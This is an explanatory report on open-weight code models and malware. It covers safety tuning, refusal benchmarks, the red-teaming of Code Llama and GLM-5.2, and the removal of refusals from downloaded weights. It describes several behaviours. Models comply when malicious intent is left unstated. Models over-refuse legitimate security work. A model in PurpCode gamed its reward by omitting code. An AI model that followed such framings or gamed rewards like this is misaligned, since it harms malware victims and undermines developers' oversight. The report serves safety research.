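# Open-Weight Code Models and Malware: Safety Tuning, Release Risk and Responsibility

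## What open-weight code models are and how they are taught to refuse

An open-weight code model is a language model, built mainly to write, complete and repair software, that its developer has published for anyone to download. Several recent ones run on a single consumer graphics card. Before publishing a model, developers commonly apply safety tuning, which is extra training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, including requests for malware (software meant to damage, spy on or extort its victims). Anyone who has a copy of the model can undo that training, and the developer cannot detect or reverse this. The dispute over open release is largely about how much protection the refusals provided and how much harm follows once they are removed.

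### Weights, downloads and services

A language model takes a passage of text, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Most of the computation is multiplication by a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training software sets the weights by running text through the model, measuring how poorly the model predicted each next token, and shifting the weights slightly towards values that would have predicted it better. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, including its knowledge of Python and its tendency to refuse some requests. The model contains no separate list of forbidden topics that an engineer could read or lock.

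People use a model either through a hosted service or by downloading its weights. A hosted service keeps the weights on a company's computers, and the user sends requests over the internet. The company can log and screen those requests, close an account or quickly replace the model. A user who downloads the weights runs them on a private machine, with no connection to the developer.

Some models, such as the French company Mistral's code model Devstral Small 2, are available both as a paid service and as a download. Mistral AI's *Introducing* (2025), the launch announcement, lists the service at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. The downloadable weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification and commercial use. Unlike customers of the service, who send Mistral every request, people who download the weights can use the model without sending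 Mistral anything.

A model counts as open-weight whatever its licence allows, and licences vary. Meta, for instance, asks people who want its Code World Model to share their contact details, and limits the model to non-commercial research. These terms rely on people choosing to follow them, since they have no technical effect on a copy someone has already downloaded.

### What makes a code model, and what makes one small

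Developers usually build a code model by training a general-purpose language model further on code. Meta built Code Llama this way from Llama 2, and *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes the process in unusual detail. Meta trained most versions on a further 500 billion tokens, of which 85% were code, 8% were text about code, such as programmers' questions and answers, and 7% were ordinary prose. For a given training budget, starting from Llama 2 worked better than training the same architecture on code alone.

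The boundary between code models and general models has since blurred. InsiderLLM's *Qwen3-Coder on RTX 3090 and 3060*, which reports a hobbyist's tests, compared two Alibaba models, a 30-billion-parameter code model and a 27-billion-parameter general model. They tied on one set of programming exercises. On another, the code model scored 61% and the general model 84%, though two thirds of the code model's failures were correct code followed by an explanation that the test software could not run. The code model was about five times as fast. A general model that programs this well raises the same questions about malware as a code model, and several of the current examples are general models built with programming in mind.

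"Small" here means that the model fits on one workstation or one consumer graphics card, and memory currently limits such models to around 35 billion parameters. Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so 30 billion parameters need roughly 60 gigabytes (GB), far more than a consumer card holds. Quantisation reduces this by rounding every weight to a coarser value that takes fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, the same weights need about a quarter of the space, plus working memory for the text being processed.

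Meta's Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August 2026, is a typical case. It has 30 billion parameters, and Open Source For You's *Meta Open Sources Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantisation cut the memory it needs from 55 GB to between 18 and 20 GB. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026), it was distilled from a larger model, Muse Spark, meaning it was trained to imitate that model, and was built for agentic tasks on consumer hardware. In agentic tasks, a model works through many steps, running commands and reading the results as it goes. Hugging Face, which hosts the download, lists coding first among the intended uses in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

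Alibaba released the still newer Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December 2026 under Apache 2.0, for local deployment, coding and long agent tasks, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The model has 35 billion parameters but activates only about 3 billion for each token. This design, a mixture of experts, makes the model much faster but barely reduces the memory it needs. *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of other developers' models, puts the weights at 20.5 to 24.7 GB at 4 bits and 40.5 GB at 8 bits. These figures assume that a large lookup table stays on disk. The table probably explains why the download page from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, gives a total of 57 billion parameters instead of 35 billion.

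A model's size predicts its ability less well than it used to. In Alibaba's own tests, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Qwen3.8-Flash, a model in the hundred-billion-parameter class, at software engineering and at generating whole code repositories. Devstral Small 2, now a year old, has 24 billion parameters and runs on a consumer graphics card or without one. Mistral AI reports that it scored 68.0% on a test built from real software bugs, against 72.2% for a related model five times its size that needs at least four data-centre processors.

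Parameter count is an imperfect guide to the hardware a model needs. Code World Model has 32 billion parameters, and Meta specifies that even a quantised copy needs a processor with 80 GB of memory, which most desktop computers don't have.

### How safety tuning works

The first and longest phase of training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If it receives the opening lines of a program, it writes the rest. It learns this by predicting what comes next in text such as files and forum threads, and it learns to refuse only from places where people in that text refused something. Developers then train the base model to follow instructions, and safety tuning usually happens in the same phase, with the same methods.

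Demonstrations come first. Human annotators, or another model, produce pairs of a request *x* and a good answer *y*. Where the request is harmless, *y* is a helpful reply, and where the request is for something like ransomware, *y* is a refusal, perhaps with a sentence of explanation. Training then lowers the quantity

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the *t*-th token of the answer and p is the probability that the model gave it. Lowering this sum makes the demonstrated answer more likely whenever a similar request arrives. The calculation is identical for a refusal and for a sorting function. How far the lesson spreads depends on which requests come out as "similar" inside the model, and nobody specifies that directly. Developers choose the examples and then test what the model made of them.

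Preference training refines the result. Raters see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. A standard formula ties the scores to the choices:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,a) − r(x,b))).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them. As the gap grows, it predicts that a larger share will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developer can then use reinforcement learning to adjust the model towards answers that score well. A simpler option is rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers and the developer uses the highest-scoring one as a new demonstration. Other methods train the model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

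Preference data reflects the developer's judgement about which requests a model should refuse. If raters reward caution in every doubtful case, the model will frustrate security professionals, who need to discuss attacks to stop them, but if they reward helpfulness instead, it will assist more people with bad aims.

Filters leave the model's weights unchanged. A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that checks requests before they reach the main model, or answers before they reach the user, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. When a company hosts the model, the filter runs on the company's machines, where users cannot switch it off and engineers can update it as new abuses appear. A developer can also publish a filter alongside open weights, but each downloader then decides whether to run it. Of these protections, only the trained refusals are built into the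 downloaded weights, and the downloader can change those weights.

### Code Llama as a worked case

Code Llama is three years old and far behind current models, but its developers documented their safety tuning in enough detail to follow. They released the base models and a tuned version, Code Llama - Instruct, and only the tuned version went through the steps below.

For safety training, Rozière and colleagues mostly reused the instruction data that Meta had already collected for Llama 2, so that Code Llama would inherit the older model's behavior. The data held thousands of demonstrations and millions of rejection-sampling examples, each a dialogue of several turns, and covered both helpfulness and safety. It included hostile requests paired with safe answers from Llama 2. The researchers also used requests that addressed risks specific to code.

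That data contained few programming tasks, and paying professional developers to write more would have been expensive, so the team generated them. Llama 2 wrote 62,000 interview-style programming questions, and removing duplicates left about 52,000. For each question, a small Code Llama model wrote a set of tests and ten candidate solutions, and the team kept the first solution that passed. This produced about 14,000 worked examples. Running a program can show whether it works but not whether the person who asked for it meant harm, so the safety training could not use the same method and relied on human judgement, passed on through Llama 2.

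The automatic safety tests showed large gains. In the 34-billion-parameter version, the share of toxic outputs on a test of hateful language fell from 17.62% to zero, and the share of answers both truthful and informative on a test of common misconceptions rose from 34.64% to 47.37%. A third test measured bias in how the model writes about different groups of people. None of the three tests involves malware, and the team warned that such tests alone do not measure all the risks.

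To test for malicious code, Meta used red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It ran three exercises with 25 employees, including specialists in malware development and offensive security. The team also gave the red-teamers' prompts for malicious code to both Code Llama and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and scored the replies with Llama 2's safety reward model. Code Llama's replies tended to score as safer. That comparison deserves some caution because the reward model came from the same project as Code Llama's safety training, which gave Code Llama an advantage. The comparison also produced a distribution of scores rather than a refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Later researchers measured refusal rates directly.

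Rozière and colleagues found that longer tuning tended to make the model a worse programmer because the tuning data put safety first, so they looked for a balance between safety and coding skill. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 48.8% at the first attempt before tuning and 41.5% after it, a drop that the team attributed partly to excessive caution. But the same model gained two points on a second set of problems, and the two smaller models improved on both sets. These results support a real tension between the two goals, at least when tuning goes on too long, but they don't show that every developer must accept a loss of coding skill.

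### Why intent is hard to read from a request for code

The red-teamers paid particular attention to requests that never mention a harmful purpose. Code Llama refused to help write ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. But it complied when asked for a script to encrypt every file in a user's home directory. Rozière and colleagues considered the refusal right and explained the compliance by noting that such a script has benign uses.

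People encrypt their own files before selling a laptop or moving a backup, and a script that does this performs the same central operation as ransomware. The differences are whose files they are, whether the owner agreed and who keeps the key. A request for the script need not mention any of these, and a user who does mention them may be lying. Such a request is dual-use, meaning that the code can serve both lawful and criminal ends. Hate speech is an easier target for safety tuning because much of the harm is in the words themselves, while the harm in an encryption script depends on where somebody later runs it.

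Refusing all such requests would be a poor answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in a thousand people who ask for a file-encryption script intends a crime. A model that always refuses turns away 999 honest users for each criminal, who may find the same function in an ordinary software library, while a model that always complies helps the criminal every time. Better training can teach a model to pick up on context, such as a mention of ransom notes or of avoiding antivirus software, but it cannot supply facts that the user left out. A company running a model as a service can at least check an account's earlier requests, whereas a downloaded model has only the text it is given.

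Models also make the opposite mistake and refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous. Code Llama's testers found limited evidence of this. In one example, the model refused a request about "killing" a process, the usual term for stopping a running program, but answered after a slight rewording. This suggests that the model had learned to judge requests by their wording as well as their substance.

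Some of the red-teamers with malware experience doubted that this mattered much. One wrote that "producing source code isn't the actual gap", but allowed that a model might help unskilled attackers improve their scripts step by step. Another thought the models of the day could not produce advanced malware. They were judging the systems of 2023, and it would take testing to find out how well their views hold for a model like Qwen4-35B-A3B.

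### The parties in the chain

Five parties can be involved when a model helps to cause damage. The developer, such as Alibaba or Meta, trains the model and publishes the weights. A modifier changes the weights and passes the result on. Unsloth, for example, compresses models for home computers, and other modifiers remove the refusals. A host, such as Hugging Face, stores models for download or runs them for others, and may also offer tools for modifying them. Hugging Face's page for Qwen's new model, for instance, includes instructions for further training and quantisation. The user runs the model and decides what to do with the code. The victim, who may lose files or money, usually has no dealings with the other four.

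## How often code models refuse requests for malware

A code model may refuse most questions about harmful subjects and still write a good deal of the malicious code that users ask for, so its published refusal rate can depend on how many requests of each kind the testers included. The rate also depends on the person or program that decided which replies counted as refusals.

### How researchers measure refusal

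To test how often a model refuses, researchers send it a set of requests, usually with no earlier conversation, and a judge labels each reply. The compliance rate is the share of requests that the model carried out. This rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because a model may misread a request or return unrelated code.

Another language model usually judges whether a reply is a refusal, because people take too long to read thousands of programs. Testers have to decide how it should treat borderline replies, such as one that declines to write ransomware but explains how to keep safe backups, or one that supplies the program with a warning about the law. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) used four labels: a plain refusal, a refusal with harmless information, an answer with a warning, and a direct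 answer. Testers who use only two labels have to count the middle cases as either refusals or answers, so two teams can report different refusal rates for identical replies.

Few testers check whether independent judges would label the replies the same way. Young and Moody (2026) criticise earlier benchmarks for this in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*. Their companion review covers thirteen public request sets, which range from 100 to 12,662 requests. None came with Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several judges, for its refusal labels.

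Kappa measures how far judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the share of pairs of judges who gave an item the same label, averaged over all items. If four of five judges call a reply a refusal, six of the ten pairs agree, and that item counts as 0.6. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the judges assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. If two labels are used equally often, Pₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so judges who agree on 90% of pairs score (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On a widely used scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher ones are "almost perfect".

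Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the labels are the same. If 95% of all labels are "complied", chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and judges who agree on 90% of pairs have a kappa of about −0.05. A low kappa can therefore result from a lopsided set of replies as well as from careless judging, so readers also need the raw agreement.

The missing figure would matter less if automatic judges were reliably accurate. For MalwareBench, one of the thirteen sets, three annotators labelled 300 replies by hand. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with their labels about 80% of the time, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini about 67%. The labels also graded code quality, so not all of the disagreement was about refusals, but errors this frequent could easily hide a difference of a few points between two models. Human ratings are imperfect too. Young and Moody cite research on conversation safety in which GPT-4's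 ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the reference labels, compared with 0.51 for the median human annotator.

The sets also omit many of the ways people now use code models. Ten of the thirteen contain only single requests with single replies, although programmers increasingly let a model work through many steps on its own. Many sets cover ransomware, spyware and phishing, but few cover attacks on firmware or software package supply chains. One set contains requests that never mention a harmful aim, and answering those is arguably a different failure from not refusing.

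### Questions about harm and requests for working code

A user can ask a model to write a program that secretly records keystrokes, or to explain how such programs work. A finished program is ready to use, while someone with only an explanation still has to write one. Young and Moody object that testers routinely combine both kinds of request and report a single refusal rate.

They think it plausible that models handle the two kinds differently, but leave the question open for a companion benchmark of thirteen coding models, which they still described as unpublished in spring 2026.

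If a model refuses one kind of request more often than the other, its score can depend heavily on the mix. A hypothetical model that refuses 95% of questions and 40% of code requests would score 67.5% on a set with equal numbers of each. On a set with 80% questions, it would score 84%, although it would still write the malicious code for 60% of code requests. The mixes in real sets vary even more. By Young and Moody's count, about three quarters of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used general set from 2023, ask for information, while all 473 in RMCBench ask for code. The hypothetical model would score about 81% on AdvBench and 40% on RMCBench.

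To separate requests for code from requests for knowledge, Young and Moody had five language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, classify 3,133 requests from four public sets. A label needed the votes of at least three models. All five agreed on 69.3% of the requests. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.876 on the 2,488 requests where every model gave a usable answer. For RMCBench, one of the four sets, kappa was −0.001 because almost every label was "code", which put chance agreement close to 1. These figures measure agreement on the type of request, not on whether a model refused it.

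Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, later enlarged the collection to 4,748 code requests and 1,923 knowledge requests from eight sets. Kappa was lower, at 0.767, but the old and new panels of judges gave the same label to 94.45% of the requests that both had seen. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next was on both panels, although Young and Moody present this as a test with no judge in common, and one of the new judges, GLM-5.1, is closely related to an old one. Even so, the distinction between code and knowledge requests seems reliable enough to use in tests.

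Even with the two kinds separated, a difference in refusal rates could come from the subject of the requests or from the models' training, rather than from the form of the request. The 388 questions in the first collection all come from AdvBench and cover subjects from terrorism to insider trading, while most of the code requests concern hacking and malware. A model might refuse more often when the subject is terrorism. Developers have also had AdvBench for three years, and some may have trained their models on it or on similar requests. The collection does allow a fairer comparison, because 129 of its code requests also come from AdvBench.

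One test that compared prose and code on the same subjects did find a gap. In *TechHazardQA*, described in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), models answered questions on sensitive technical subjects in either prose or pseudocode, which outlines a program's steps without exact syntax. On biotechnology, judges marked 48.7% of the pseudocode answers from Meta's Llama-2-13b as harmful, against 10.5% of its prose answers. Both Llama models in the test showed this pattern on every subject. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B showed the reverse, so the effect is common but not universal. All of these models are now very old.

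Models may be least likely to refuse requests that already include malicious code. Young and Moody report that the eleven models in the original RMCBench tests refused 28.71% of requests on average, but only 11.52% when asked to complete or translate existing code. On MalwareBench's plain requests, which also ask only for code, a different and larger group of models averaged about 61%. This gap shows that a refusal rate means little without details of the requests and models tested.

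One likely cause of low refusal rates on code is that harmful intent is harder to see in programming requests. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* that a cyber request often loses its visible malice once it is written as a technical specification. The crime is explicit in a question about how to rob people, whereas a specification may mention only files, network connections and timing. Training data probably contributes too. Code Llama's safety examples, for instance, contained few programming tasks. A model trained on thousands of refusals of harmful questions, but far fewer refusals of harmful specifications, has had less chance to learn to refuse the specifications. Neither explanation has been decisively tested, and both could be true.

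### What a refusal rate leaves out

A model that complies may still produce useless code. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RedCode*, were among the first to test for this. They asked 19 language models, working as agents, to complete 160 outlines of malicious functions from eight families of malware. They then assessed the code with language models and with VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. More capable models, including GPT-4, tended to write more sophisticated and effective malware.

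RedCode's other part tested whether agents would carry out risky operations, such as deleting a sensitive system file, in more than 4,000 cases. The agents worked in a sealed-off environment, and for many of the cases a script then checked whether the damage had happened, which is a sounder method than asking a language model to judge a transcript. In this part, stronger models sometimes had higher rejection rates than weaker ones. Agents also rejected dangerous operations less often when the request described them in ordinary language than when it supplied the code. This does not necessarily contradict the TechHazardQA result, because both versions asked the agent to act and neither asked for an explanation.

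The models in RedCode are long out of date, but it exposed a problem that remains, which is that a model that refuses more requests for malware can still produce more working malware. In a hypothetical example, one model complies with 60% of requests and 10% of its programs work, while a stronger model complies with 30% and half of its programs work. Out of 100 requests, the first produces 6 working programs and the second 15, so the second is more useful to a criminal. A test of safety tuning therefore needs some measure of whether the code works, which is much harder to obtain than a refusal label.

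Al-Kaswan and colleagues at Delft tested a much wider range of models, 70 in all, some open and some closed. They wrote 509 requests covering copyright violations, malware, and unfair or dangerous uses of software. They excluded vague and dual-use requests, so there was little justification for complying with the rest. People labelled a sample of the replies, and the team trained a small classifier on those labels to grade the others.

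Larger models tended to give more helpful answers and fewer harmful ones. Models built for code did no better than general models. Malware was one of the categories in which models struggled most. Some models did significantly worse after further training.

These results are discouraging for code models small enough to run on a workstation, because smaller models tended to refuse less often and specialising in code did not make models refuse more. But the size trend is a correlation across models from many developers, and the companies that can afford to train large models may also spend more on safety tuning. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also found consistent behaviour within some model families, which suggests that the developer's methods matter as well as the parameter count. The study dates from April 2025, several generations of small models ago, so it is weak evidence about the refusal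 rate of any model released this year.

### GLM-5.2 and requests without stated malice

A more recent test, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), shows how sharply a model's behaviour can change when the user states no bad purpose. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a US government body that tests AI models. GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. CAISI ran it on data-centre processors and judged it probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June 2026.

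CAISI first tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with offensive hacking, such as developing malicious code, carrying out sabotage and evading common defences. Because many security tasks are dual-use, the testers gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test. In each task, the model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and tries to build a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make software do something its owner did not allow. Each task could run to 300 messages. CAISI counted how many messages the model completed before refusing to continue, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

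Some of these ten may not be failures, since security researchers build exploits to show that a flaw is serious, and nothing in an ExploitBench task marks the user as a criminal. But a criminal could just as easily leave out the purpose. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive work when the request lacks openly malicious framing. Based on these results, the model may have learned to react more to stated intent than to what the code would do. This is uncertain because there are only two sets of tasks, and they differ in length and format as well as wording.

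The sample is also small. A model that refused 26% of such tasks on average would still refuse none of ten independent tasks about one time in twenty. These ten all concern the same piece of software, so they may not be independent. The result shows that the model does not reliably decline exploit work, but it cannot give a precise refusal rate.

CAISI also compared GLM-5.2 with American models. It tested the American models with their companies' filters switched on, as ordinary customers would use them, and ran GLM-5.2 and two other Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters, as someone who downloaded them might. The comparison fairly reflects what users get, but it does not isolate the effect of safety tuning, because part of any American advantage may come from filters that run outside the model.

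### Better tuning and the cost in wrongful refusals

Code models may refuse malicious requests poorly because most safety training has focused on conversation. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model, small enough for a workstation, on the neglected coding cases, so that it reasons about security before it answers. They wanted it to decline malicious requests and to avoid accidental security holes in the code it writes for honest users.

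In the first stage, which the team calls rule learning, the team gives a model the relevant safety rules and has it write answers. Under these rules, the model must analyse what the user wants, work through a checklist, and then either refuse or help with the safe part of the request. The rules also list things it should allow, such as explanations of security concepts. Automatic checkers discard answers that break the rules or fail to solve the problem. The team then trains the model on the remaining answers with only a short reminder of the rules, so that it learns to recall them.

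The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each request, and the checkers score them. A program that analyses code looks for security flaws, tests establish whether the code works, and a language model judges whether the answer assists an attack. The training then favours answers that beat the average for the same request. Each answer's advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

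where r is its reward. A positive advantage makes similar answers more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

At first, the team gave a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The model learned to answer without code, because such answers always counted as secure and earned the full reward even though they didn't help the programmer. The team then changed the rewards for secure-coding tasks to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal and 0 for flawed code. If four answers to one request consist of one secure program, one refusal and two flawed programs, the average reward is 0.45. The advantages are then about 1.2 for the secure program, 0.8 for the refusal and −1.0 for each flawed program.

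The team also mixed in basic security questions and penalised the model if it refused them, answered them unsafely or went off topic. Liu and colleagues report that the finished model was safer on cybersecurity tests than OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two strong models at the time. It refused fewer harmless requests than before the training, in general and on security topics, and remained useful for programming. The team won the defenders' prize in Amazon's 2025 Nova AI Challenge, a contest on the security of coding assistants.

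This is good evidence that a small model can become more careful and remain useful. It is weaker evidence about how the model would treat a malicious request worded to seem neutral, because the judge can only mark down assistance that it recognises as malicious. The training set included about 24,000 basic requests for help with malicious activity, far more than most of the public tests contain, but both the model and the judge would have difficulty identifying a malicious request that shows no sign of malice.

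Wrongful refusals, or over-refusals, deserve as much attention as wrongful compliance, since a model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate. Researchers measure them with harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which tests a training method on five small models, reports that average over-refusal fell from 10.52% to 2.73%. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an Alibaba code model, it fell from 10.84% to 0.40%. The average score on a set of short programming problems rose from 41.95% to 48.41%, with gains in four of the five models. These results and PurpCode's suggest that safety tuning doesn't have to make a code model worse at its job. Code Llama's developers saw such a loss in their largest model, but it now seems more likely to have come from how they tuned it than from safety tuning in general.

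A model that rarely refuses harmless requests on a general test may still refuse to help security staff. Their ordinary work involves malware samples, exploits and stolen passwords, so their requests look much more like attacks than typical harmless test questions do. Scale Labs, a research group at the data company Scale AI, collected requests from real defenders and found that models refused legitimate work. Models refused more often when users said they were authorised. Scale Labs attributes this partly to models reacting to alarming words instead of reasoning about intent, and argues that testers should measure harmful compliance and refusals of defenders together.

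It also proposes that proof of authorisation should reach the model as a signal from the surrounding system rather than as a claim typed into the request. A company that runs a model as a service could do this by checking who its customers are. The proposal would not help much with a downloaded model, because whoever runs it controls the surrounding system and can set the signal as they like.

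## What changes once the weights are public

A developer who publishes a code model's weights loses most of the controls that a hosted service allows, including monitoring, filters, account bans, patches and withdrawal. The trained refusals remain, but they give weak protection because training a model to refuse doesn't remove its ability to write malware.

### Which controls survive publication

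A company that hosts a model can compare an account's requests over days or weeks, and may notice a purpose that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company keeps customer data from its model Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to study attempts to get round the safeguards, and concedes that this is a disadvantage with customers. A developer has no such record for downloaded copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that researchers struggle even to find out how far an open model has spread. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month, but a download count does not show how people used the model.

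Filters become optional, though a company that builds a product on an open model may well want one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Mistral has released a small filter model, Shieldstral. It may help an honest company police its users, but Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable, so it won't stop a criminal working alone.

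The developer of an open-weight model cannot ban people who download it, because they have no account with the developer. A company that runs the model for paying customers has some control, since it can log requests and close accounts, but a customer who loses access can still download the same weights.

When engineers patch a hosted model, every user gets the change at once. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Businesses that built the old version into their products keep its flaws until they replace it, and someone who wants malware has good reason to keep whichever version is easier to misuse.

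Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer withdraw it. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI could not have reversed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in this way.

Anthropic had to go further on 12 June 2026, when it received a US government order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. It announced the same day that it was disabling both for all customers. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. It thought the weakness too minor to justify a recall, but complied. The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions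 on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime. A similar order could make a developer stop distributing an open model, but copies already downloaded would all keep working.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A model's weights are files, and copying them leaves the original intact. A compressed copy of Muse Glimmer is around 20 GB and fits on a cheap memory stick.

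A company can let customers use a model through an app, send it requests from other software, or pay to adapt it to a particular job, all while keeping the weights on its own machines. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become publicly available, because until then the developer can still revoke access or shut the system down.

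Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can slow a model's spread by removing it. Some people will not find another copy, and Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. More determined ones can look for a copy that somebody has kept or uploaded elsewhere, so takedowns are least effective against the most dangerous users.

This permanence also has advantages. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight because of a dispute between the company and the government, which could not happen to a firm that runs an open model on its own hardware. Such a firm also keeps its code and data to itself. But a developer can release a withheld model later and cannot recall a published one, so its tests before release have to allow for kinds of misuse that nobody has tried yet.

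### Refusing and lacking a skill

Safety tuning teaches a model when to refuse, but most of what the model would need to answer comes from the much longer first phase of training and stays in the weights. A user gets no ransomware from a model that refuses to write it or from one that can't. But if someone alters the weights to remove the refusals, the first model can use a skill it already has, while the second would still have to learn it, which takes suitable data, money and expertise.

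Removing refusals is cheap for anyone who has the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of text models have been altered to remove refusals. People adapting a model for a harmless task can also weaken its refusals by accident.

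Deleting the skill itself would protect better, but this is hard to do after training. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested a range of methods on harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills, such as recalling facts and executing code. A method had to be usable after a test had exposed a dangerous skill, resist attempts to restore the skill, and leave related useful skills intact. No method met all three requirements. Removal is especially difficult in code models because ransomware and backup software draw on much the same knowledge of files and encryption.

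### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, set out to measure how much of a model's apparent safety depends on its refusals. The researchers, who work at the safety organisation FAR.AI, define the safety gap as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. By effective dangerous capability they mean the capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. To measure that directly, they would have needed realistic dangerous requests with expert answers. They knew of no such collection and thought that publishing one could be a security risk, so they measured two simpler things and multiplied them:

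usable capability = skill × compliance.

Skill is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a test of hazardous knowledge, and compliance is the share of harmful requests it complies with. A model with 40% skill and 10% compliance has a usable capability of 0.40 × 0.10, or 4%. If its safety tuning is removed, it complies with every request and its usable capability rises to 40%, a safety gap of 36 points. A model with 60% skill and the same initial compliance goes from 6% to 60%, a gap of 54 points. A tester who examined only the released versions would measure 4% and 6%, and might conclude that the models were about equally safe.

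If stripping leaves skill *s* unchanged and raises compliance from *c* to 100%, the gap between the original and stripped models' scores is *s* × (1 − *c*). Better refusals therefore make the gap wider. If two models each had 40% skill, one that refused every harmful request would have a gap of 40 points and one that refused nothing would have no gap, but both would be equally capable once stripped. A narrow gap can mean that the original model's refusals were poor, so the stripped model's own score matters more for judging the danger.

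Dombrowski and colleagues tested two families of general-purpose models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, at five sizes each. The Llama models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and the Qwen models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The team measured skill with multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public test with sections on biology, chemistry and hacking. Models rarely refuse these questions because they are harmless. To measure compliance on hacking, the team used 516 questions about cyberattacks written by one language model, and used another model to judge the replies. It took both measurements before and after removing the safeguards by several methods.

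The table gives the hacking results for whichever way produced the most capable stripped model. Multiplying the published figures gives the gaps.

| Model | Skill when stripped | Compliance as released | Compliance when stripped | Safety gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 36% | 3% | 71% | 24 |
| Llama 3B | 40% | 3% | 90% | 35 |
| Llama 8B | 46% | 1% | 98% | 45 |
| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 58% | 12% | 100% | 51 |
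| Llama 405B | 62% | 5% | 87% | 51 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 41% | 58% | 97% | 16 |
| Qwen 7B | 53% | 21% | 100% | 42 |
| Qwen 32B | 62% | 21% | 100% | 49 |
| Qwen 72B | 64% | 21% | 99% | 50 |

Removing the refusals changed the skill score by at most one point in every row, which is good evidence that the tuning had suppressed answers without removing knowledge. The table omits the smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, because it had hardly any refusals to remove. It complied with 73% of the requests as released, and none of the team's attempts raised that rate.

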